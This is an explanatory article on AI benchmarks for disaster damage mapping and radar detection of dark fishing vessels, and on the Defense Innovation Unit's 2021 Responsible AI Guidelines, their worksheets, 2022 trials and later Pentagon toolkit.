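The 2026 BRIGHT Challenge chose its winner by performance on disasters absent from the training data. Entrants had to outline each building and grade its damage, using an ordinary image taken before the disaster and a radar image taken after it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, report that the leading team on familiar disasters scored 0.513 out of 1. On the new disasters, a California wildfire and a Jamaican hurricane, the same team scored 0.069 and the eventual winner scored 0.182. These scores are not comparable with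 those from xView2, because the task is harder and the measure stricter. The correlation between teams' ranks on familiar and new disasters was only 0.35, so an agency that picked the leader on familiar disasters could easily have picked the wrong model.

Emergency mapping services still rely largely on people interpreting the images by eye, as Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. For now, the models seem most useful for a first estimate of which areas have widespread destruction. They are much less reliable for deciding that a particular street needs no help.

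### Finding dark vessels by radar

Many ships broadcast their identity and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A dark vessel does not, because its crew switched the transmitter off or the law does not require one. Ordinary satellite cameras cannot see such a ship at night or through cloud, but synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can, because the satellite sends out its own microwaves and records the echoes. The satellite combines echoes collected along its path to get the sharpness of a much larger antenna. A metal ship returns much more of the signal than smooth water does, so it appears as a few bright pixels. An analyst then compares the detections with AIS records. A ship without a matching broadcast is dark, which makes it worth investigating but does not prove that it is fishing illegally.

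Paolo and colleagues built the dataset from 991 images taken by Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. The images cover 43.2 million square kilometers, counting repeated passes. The dataset contains 243,018 labeled objects, including ships, oil platforms and wind turbines. Most ships are under 40 meters long and the images have a resolution of about 20 meters, so even an expert often can't tell a fishing boat from another vessel.

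The labels came from two sources. The nonprofit Global Fishing Watch ran an automatic detector that flags spots brighter than the sea around them. The nonprofit then used a statistical model to match these spots to AIS tracks, because ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment the satellite passes. Registries and movement patterns then indicated whether a matched ship was a fishing vessel. Professional labelers also marked ships and structures by eye in 437 of the images and rated their confidence in each label. They added objects that the automatic process had missed, including ships that did not broadcast.

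The 554 training images had only the automatic labels, much as Dunnmon's medical models had learned from labels generated by rules. People had checked the images used for the final ranking, and 45% of the labels on those images came from people alone. So entrants had to find many objects of a kind that the training labels left out.

### Scores in xView3

The challenge combined five results:

score = F1(detection) × [1 + F1(near shore) + F1(vessel) + F1(fishing) + length score] / 5

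"Near shore" refers to detection within two kilometers of land, "vessel" to telling ships from fixed structures, and "fishing" to telling fishing boats from other ships. The length score is 1 minus the average relative error. The detection score multiplies everything else, so a model that scores 0.5 on detection can't get more than 0.5 overall.

| Task | Winner | Fourth place | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
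| Detection | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Detection near shore | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Vessel or structure | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Fishing or not | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Length | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The competition drew 1,900 registrants from 67 countries, according to Global Fishing Watch (2022), and offered $150,000 in prizes. The winner scored more than three times as high as the reference model, although the organizers had built that model only as a starting point and had made no real attempt to have it estimate vessel length. Entries had to process a full image, roughly 29,400 by 24,400 pixels, within 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. The winner took about 13 minutes, which is fast enough for regular monitoring.

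All the models did poorly near shore, where rocks, piers and radar echoes from land can look like ships. The training labels probably contributed to the problem, since the automatic detector that produced them had trouble there too. Poor performance near shore is a serious weakness because ships are more crowded there.

The fishing score of 0.84 is also limited to ships that were broadcasting, because the fishing labels depended on AIS data. Only 17% of the objects in the final test set had such a label. The score for dark vessels, which may be smaller and of different types than those that broadcast, is unknown.

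xView3 did not test the models on a new sea area either. The final images came from the Adriatic, the Gulf of Guinea, Iceland and Norway, and all four also appear in the training set. Even among these familiar waters, the winning model had more trouble with small ships in the Adriatic than elsewhere. Paolo and colleagues suggest that more boats there are made of materials other than metal, which would reflect radar weakly. A fleet of wooden boats off another continent could be harder still, so a fisheries agency would need to check the model against local patrol records before relying on it.

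### Later use and military interest

Paolo and colleagues report that by 2022 governments and other organizations were already fighting illegal fishing with tools based on the challenge. One entrant was a monitoring group. Skylight's *This AI is set to help stop illegal fishing. Here's how* describes the fourth-place model, from a team at the Allen Institute for AI. Announcing the winners, Dunnmon said the models would work at a speed and scale "practically impossible for human analysts alone". As with xView2, the organizers reported that people used the tools but did not publish how many inspections or arrests resulted.

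A model that finds fishing boats without transmitters can also find warships, smugglers or tankers evading sanctions. The Pentagon helped fund the dataset, and the challenge's partners included the Coast Guard and the National Maritime Intelligence-Integration Office, which tracks threats to the United States at sea. In Alaska Business' *AI as a Weapon to Defend the Seas from Illegal Fishing*, Gupta described illegal fishing as a threat to the economic security of the United States and its allies. In January 2024, after xView3, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a Pentagon partner offered $1 million for methods to forecast where vessels involved in illegal fishing would go next, Saving Seafood (2024) reported.

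## The 2021 Responsible AI Guidelines and competition with China

The xView scores did not show whether a model would work on a new disaster or in unfamiliar waters. In November 2021, the DIU published its Responsible AI Guidelines, worksheets that project teams use to work through such questions before they build anything and again once the system is in use.

Dunnmon led the development of the guidelines, according to John Allen's introduction to the Brookings Institution's January 2022 panel discussion, *Responsible AI from Principles to Practice*. Members of the Defense Innovation Unit's (DIU) AI portfolio drafted them with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*. Carol Smith and Alexandrea Van Deusen, who worked on the project at the institute, discussed it on an institute podcast in 2022. Bryce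 Goodman of the DIU coauthored the accompanying report, according to VentureBeat's *Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021).

### From five principles to a set of questions

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI. The table paraphrases their wording in Smith (2022), *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*.

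| Principle | What the Pentagon committed to |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life |
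| Governable | The department can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves |

Heather Roff, who was the main author of the principles for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, also wrote a supporting paper of 70 to 80 pages. But companies working with the DIU still did not know what to do differently and, as Dunnmon recalled at Brookings, asked "what does this mean I actually have to do?" Under the "equitable" principle, for example, the Pentagon commits to reducing bias, but the principle doesn't specify which groups a company should test or how large a gap in accuracy is acceptable. In an interview with Federal News Network, Dunnmon described a "wide gap" between stating the principles and acting on them in a given program.

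The DIU buys technology quickly, so vendors need to know early what they will have to test and document. The unit describes a military need in about two pages, aims to sign a contract within 90 days, and runs a prototype for one to two years. If the prototype meets the success criteria, the Pentagon can buy it at scale. The DIU started work on the guidelines in March 2020 and tried them on its own projects before publishing them. Dunnmon presented them as guidance for DIU programs, not as Pentagon policy.

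### The planning worksheet, applied to one project

The planning worksheet has five main questions, in a fixed order. For its training workshops, the DIU wrote an exercise about pizza-delivery drones. At Brookings, Dunnmon instead used a real example from the 2021 report, a project meant to help analysts track international criminal networks.

The software in this project builds a knowledge graph from millions of documents. Each point in the graph is a person, company or place, and each line is a relationship. Some of the software's models find names and determine whether the John Smith in one document is the same person as the John Smith in another. Others identify relationships, such as whether a sentence means that Bob is married to Jane or that he has invested in her company. The vendor, Quantifind, describes the project in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's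 "Ethical Principles for AI"*.

The worksheet starts with the task, the measure of success and the benchmark, which is how well people do the job now. Dunnmon argued that the benchmark matters because a mediocre system can be valuable where current performance is terrible, and even a very good one may add nothing if people already do well. Suppose analysts find 40 of 100 known criminal links when reading documents by hand, and 60 with the graph. That is a large improvement, even though 40 links remain unfound. If they already found 95 by hand, finding 60 with the graph would be a reason to cancel the project.

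For the knowledge graph, the main measure would be how many known cases analysts find with the system, and how quickly. The system may contain hundreds of models, each with its own error rate, and Dunnmon said that how a failure in one affects the final task is "a tricky question." If a link is correct only when four model outputs are all correct, and each is independently right 95% of the time, the link is right 81% of the time. In the DIU's report, Quantifind lists measuring both the individual models and the whole system as one of the lessons.

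The team must then check who owns the data, whether it has access to them, where they came from and whether they are relevant. The knowledge graph uses public and commercially available information, so the team has to keep checking whether the sources are as accurate as it first thought. Dunnmon said that if nobody is sure where the data came from, finding out might cost so much that the customer would do better to assign human analysts.

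The next step is to identify the end users, the other stakeholders and the person responsible for the mission. The users here are analysts, but Dunnmon also counted as stakeholders anyone whom a resulting investigation could affect. This matters because if the software merges the records of two men named John Smith, the analyst loses some time, but an innocent man may become a suspect.

The fourth question is about harms modeling, in which the team lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. Even a low error rate can matter at this scale. If one relationship in a hundred is wrong, a graph with a million relationships contains 10,000 false ones. As a safeguard, Dunnmon suggested showing analysts the document behind each relationship so they can judge whether to believe it. The choice of model also affects the risk. According to Quantifind, the DIU's report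 discusses a trade-off in which larger language models improve performance but can introduce bias and uneven results.

Finally, the team plans how to identify and correct errors and how to roll the system back to an earlier version. Dunnmon said that commercial tools usually make rollback easy, but government software often does not. Someone also has to be responsible for regularly checking the system's output, or no one may see a reason to roll it back until an investigation has already gone wrong.

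The report's other case study was in healthcare. According to the news summary *Ethics for an Automated Army*, the guidelines helped a team realize that its system for reading X-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team then tested the model on rare classes of image. Dunnmon had studied this kind of failure, known as hidden stratification, at Stanford.

### Development and deployment

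In the development phase, the team explains how it will prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of the data. For example, a criminal group that knew which public sources the knowledge graph used could plant false documents in them. The team also describes how it will monitor and report performance after release, names the people who can make and certify changes, and prepares for third-party audits.

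The deployment worksheet is a cycle with no final step. The team repeatedly checks that the task and data are still valid, reassesses harms, and runs quality control and functional tests. The checks must continue because nobody can test such a system on every input it might receive, and because conditions change. For example, a relation model trained on one year's company filings may misread the next year's if their format changes.

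Dunnmon called this phase the most important and the one that most distinguishes AI from traditional software. The knowledge graph had not yet reached it in January 2022, so he could describe only how monitoring would have to expand once people were using the system.

### The case for sometimes not deploying

The effort of upkeep was central to Dunnmon's argument in both the interview and the panel. On Federal News Network, he described building an AI system as continuous maintenance and monitoring, which someone has to do "every single day". That work may be worthwhile if the alternative is asking people to read a billion documents, but some potential users had looked at what it involved and doubted that it was. Dunnmon said this "may be the right answer".

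He made the same point at Brookings about projects already under way. If a team discovers that a system costs too much or carries an unacceptable risk, dropping it would be "a very positive outcome". The team needs the benchmark from the first planning question to tell how much value it would give up by stopping.

Dunnmon accepted, however, that people could reasonably keep using a system after some failures. He imagined a system that its users expect to work 90% of the time. When it fails, they should check whether they had foreseen that kind of failure, and if not, they need to rethink the system. If they had foreseen it, they may need to revise their estimate of how often it happens or how much damage it does, or they may reasonably continue because the alternative is worse. Written records make these judgments possible. With an expected failure rate of 10%, 13 failures in 100 uses could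 easily be chance, but 25 would almost certainly mean that the estimate was wrong.

Roff, who was on the same panel, praised the guidelines but warned against judging a project by its expense. Her example was the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose design led to people burning to death. By her account, Ford found that paying the victims would cost less than a recall. She wanted teams to define success in moral terms, such as lives saved or human welfare, and to state the assumptions behind their figures.

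This is a serious problem for any rule that weighs a system's benefits against its drawbacks. Harms modeling makes a team list possible injuries to other people, but the team still decides how much weight to give those injuries and may not suffer them itself. In Dunnmon's examples of stopping, the Pentagon would save money or avoid risk. A harder test would be a system that saves the military a great deal while putting outsiders at risk.

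Roff also worried that a unit rewarded for speed would "deploy, deploy, deploy" without thinking enough about training or how new tools would fit with older ones. She added that people often do not read documentation, and Dunnmon agreed that a large packet of paperwork would not help anyone. He called the guidelines a "best working hypothesis" that would need constant revision. Perez noted in the trade publication MeriTalk that the 2021 report was also described as unfinished.

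### What happened in 2022

Eleven technology vendors tried the guidelines on active prototypes in 2022. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* gives a rough estimate of 2 to 6 hours per worksheet, depending on the project's risk. All three worksheets would take about 6 to 18 hours, which is little for a prototype that runs for a year or more. But the DIU called the demand on staff considerable, because each project also needed a program manager, a technical expert and support from a team specializing in responsible AI.

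Several vendors at first gave answers too short for the DIU to judge whether they were following the guidelines. One hesitated to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. The DIU resolved the concern by promising confidentiality and asking the vendor to describe its metrics rather than share its source code. Other companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law. They were not, but a contract could require a company to complete the worksheets to the DIU's satisfaction.

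The DIU said that success meant a team had at least found and documented the issues, even if it had not resolved them, so a completed worksheet did not mean that a system was safe. This standard makes it easier for a vendor to be honest about weaknesses, but an official still has to read the answers before approving anything.

The biggest weakness was in deployment, the phase Dunnmon considered most important. The Pentagon often lacked the staff or tools to monitor vendors' systems and relied on the vendors to do it. Pentagon customers rarely set aside money for monitoring, and most vendors that reached this phase were slow or reluctant to share their plans for maintaining their models. Vendors prepared for the "third-party auditing" in the development worksheet, but the DIU knew of no audit of any deployed AI system in the US defense establishment.

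The DIU also reported that vendors with a good grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and it recommended considering that grasp when choosing contractors. This is weak evidence that the guidelines improve a product, because there were 11 vendors and the DIU published no figures. Competent companies may be better at both responsible AI and product development. Quantifind said that the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices. If answers on responsible AI help win contracts, companies will also have a reason to make their answers sound better.

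Dunnmon and Smith made larger claims in their text for Emerj, writing that the guidelines had sped up programs and "helped avoid potential bad outcomes". The X-ray case makes the claim about bad outcomes plausible. Testing whether the guidelines sped up programs would require comparing similar projects with and without the worksheets, and the DIU's review contains no such comparison.

### Autonomous weapons

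The guidelines do not mention autonomous weapons, and VentureBeat, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reported that critics would likely object to the omission. The projects the DIU listed covered predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chains. But the unit works for a military, and many AI workers were already uneasy about such work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program to develop AI for surveillance.

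Goodman replied that the guidelines could not reliably fix every case of biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and that they might not apply to national security systems that could not be deployed responsibly.

That fairly describes what a worksheet can do, but it does not answer the objection. The guidelines do not rule out any type of weapon, so two teams could answer the questions about a weapon with equal care, and one could conclude that nobody should build it while the other goes ahead. For someone who believes that a machine should never choose whom to kill, better data and a working off switch do not remove the problem. *Ethics for an Automated Army* took this view and supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

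### The Pentagon's later toolkit

By November 2021 the DIU had also shared the guidelines with civilian bodies, including the Transportation Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and with groups working on ethics elsewhere in government. Their clearest later influence was inside the Pentagon, where the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) based its Responsible AI Toolkit partly on them. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, which was still online in September 2025, also credits a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an engineering standard on ethical design.

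The CDAO's toolkit keeps much of the DIU's approach. Teams write "statements of concern", short descriptions of possible risks that they can track as the project develops, and answer questions about expected failures, how to detect them and whether they can roll back or stop the system. The toolkit also addresses some of the difficulties the DIU reported in 2022. Users can select the parts relevant to their project, and each question shows who should answer it. The toolkit lists more than 70 tools for reducing risks or improving systems, and includes a separate guide to identifying risks. It does not itself provide the money or trained auditors that the DIU said were missing.

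The toolkit also extends this approach to autonomous weapons. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* connects the toolkit with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior review of certain systems before development and again before use. Teams can use the toolkit to show that such a system is consistent with the five principles. This partly fills the gap in the 2021 guidelines, but does not settle whether the military should build the weapon at all.

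### Competition with China

Supporters of the guidelines sometimes presented them as a contrast with China. Federal News Network host Tom Temin opened his interview with Dunnmon by saying that the United States, unlike China, had a policy of ethical and unbiased AI. At Brookings, Allen said that China and Russia had "no qualms" about using AI to strengthen authoritarian rule. On the same panel, Michael Gibson of the British defense ministry described responsible AI as part of projecting democratic values abroad.

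Dunnmon did not take up the comparison in either conversation. He defended the guidelines on practical grounds, arguing that they help a team decide whether a system is worth building and keep it working afterward. That argument would hold even if the United States had no rival. But competition could make the guidelines harder to follow, because an official who fears falling behind has less reason to accept that a system is not worth building. The panel's moderator, Melanie Sisson, asked how to reconcile detailed documentation with the pressure to move quickly. Roff answered that documentation was necessary but that the Pentagon needed to streamline it and share its lessons more widely.
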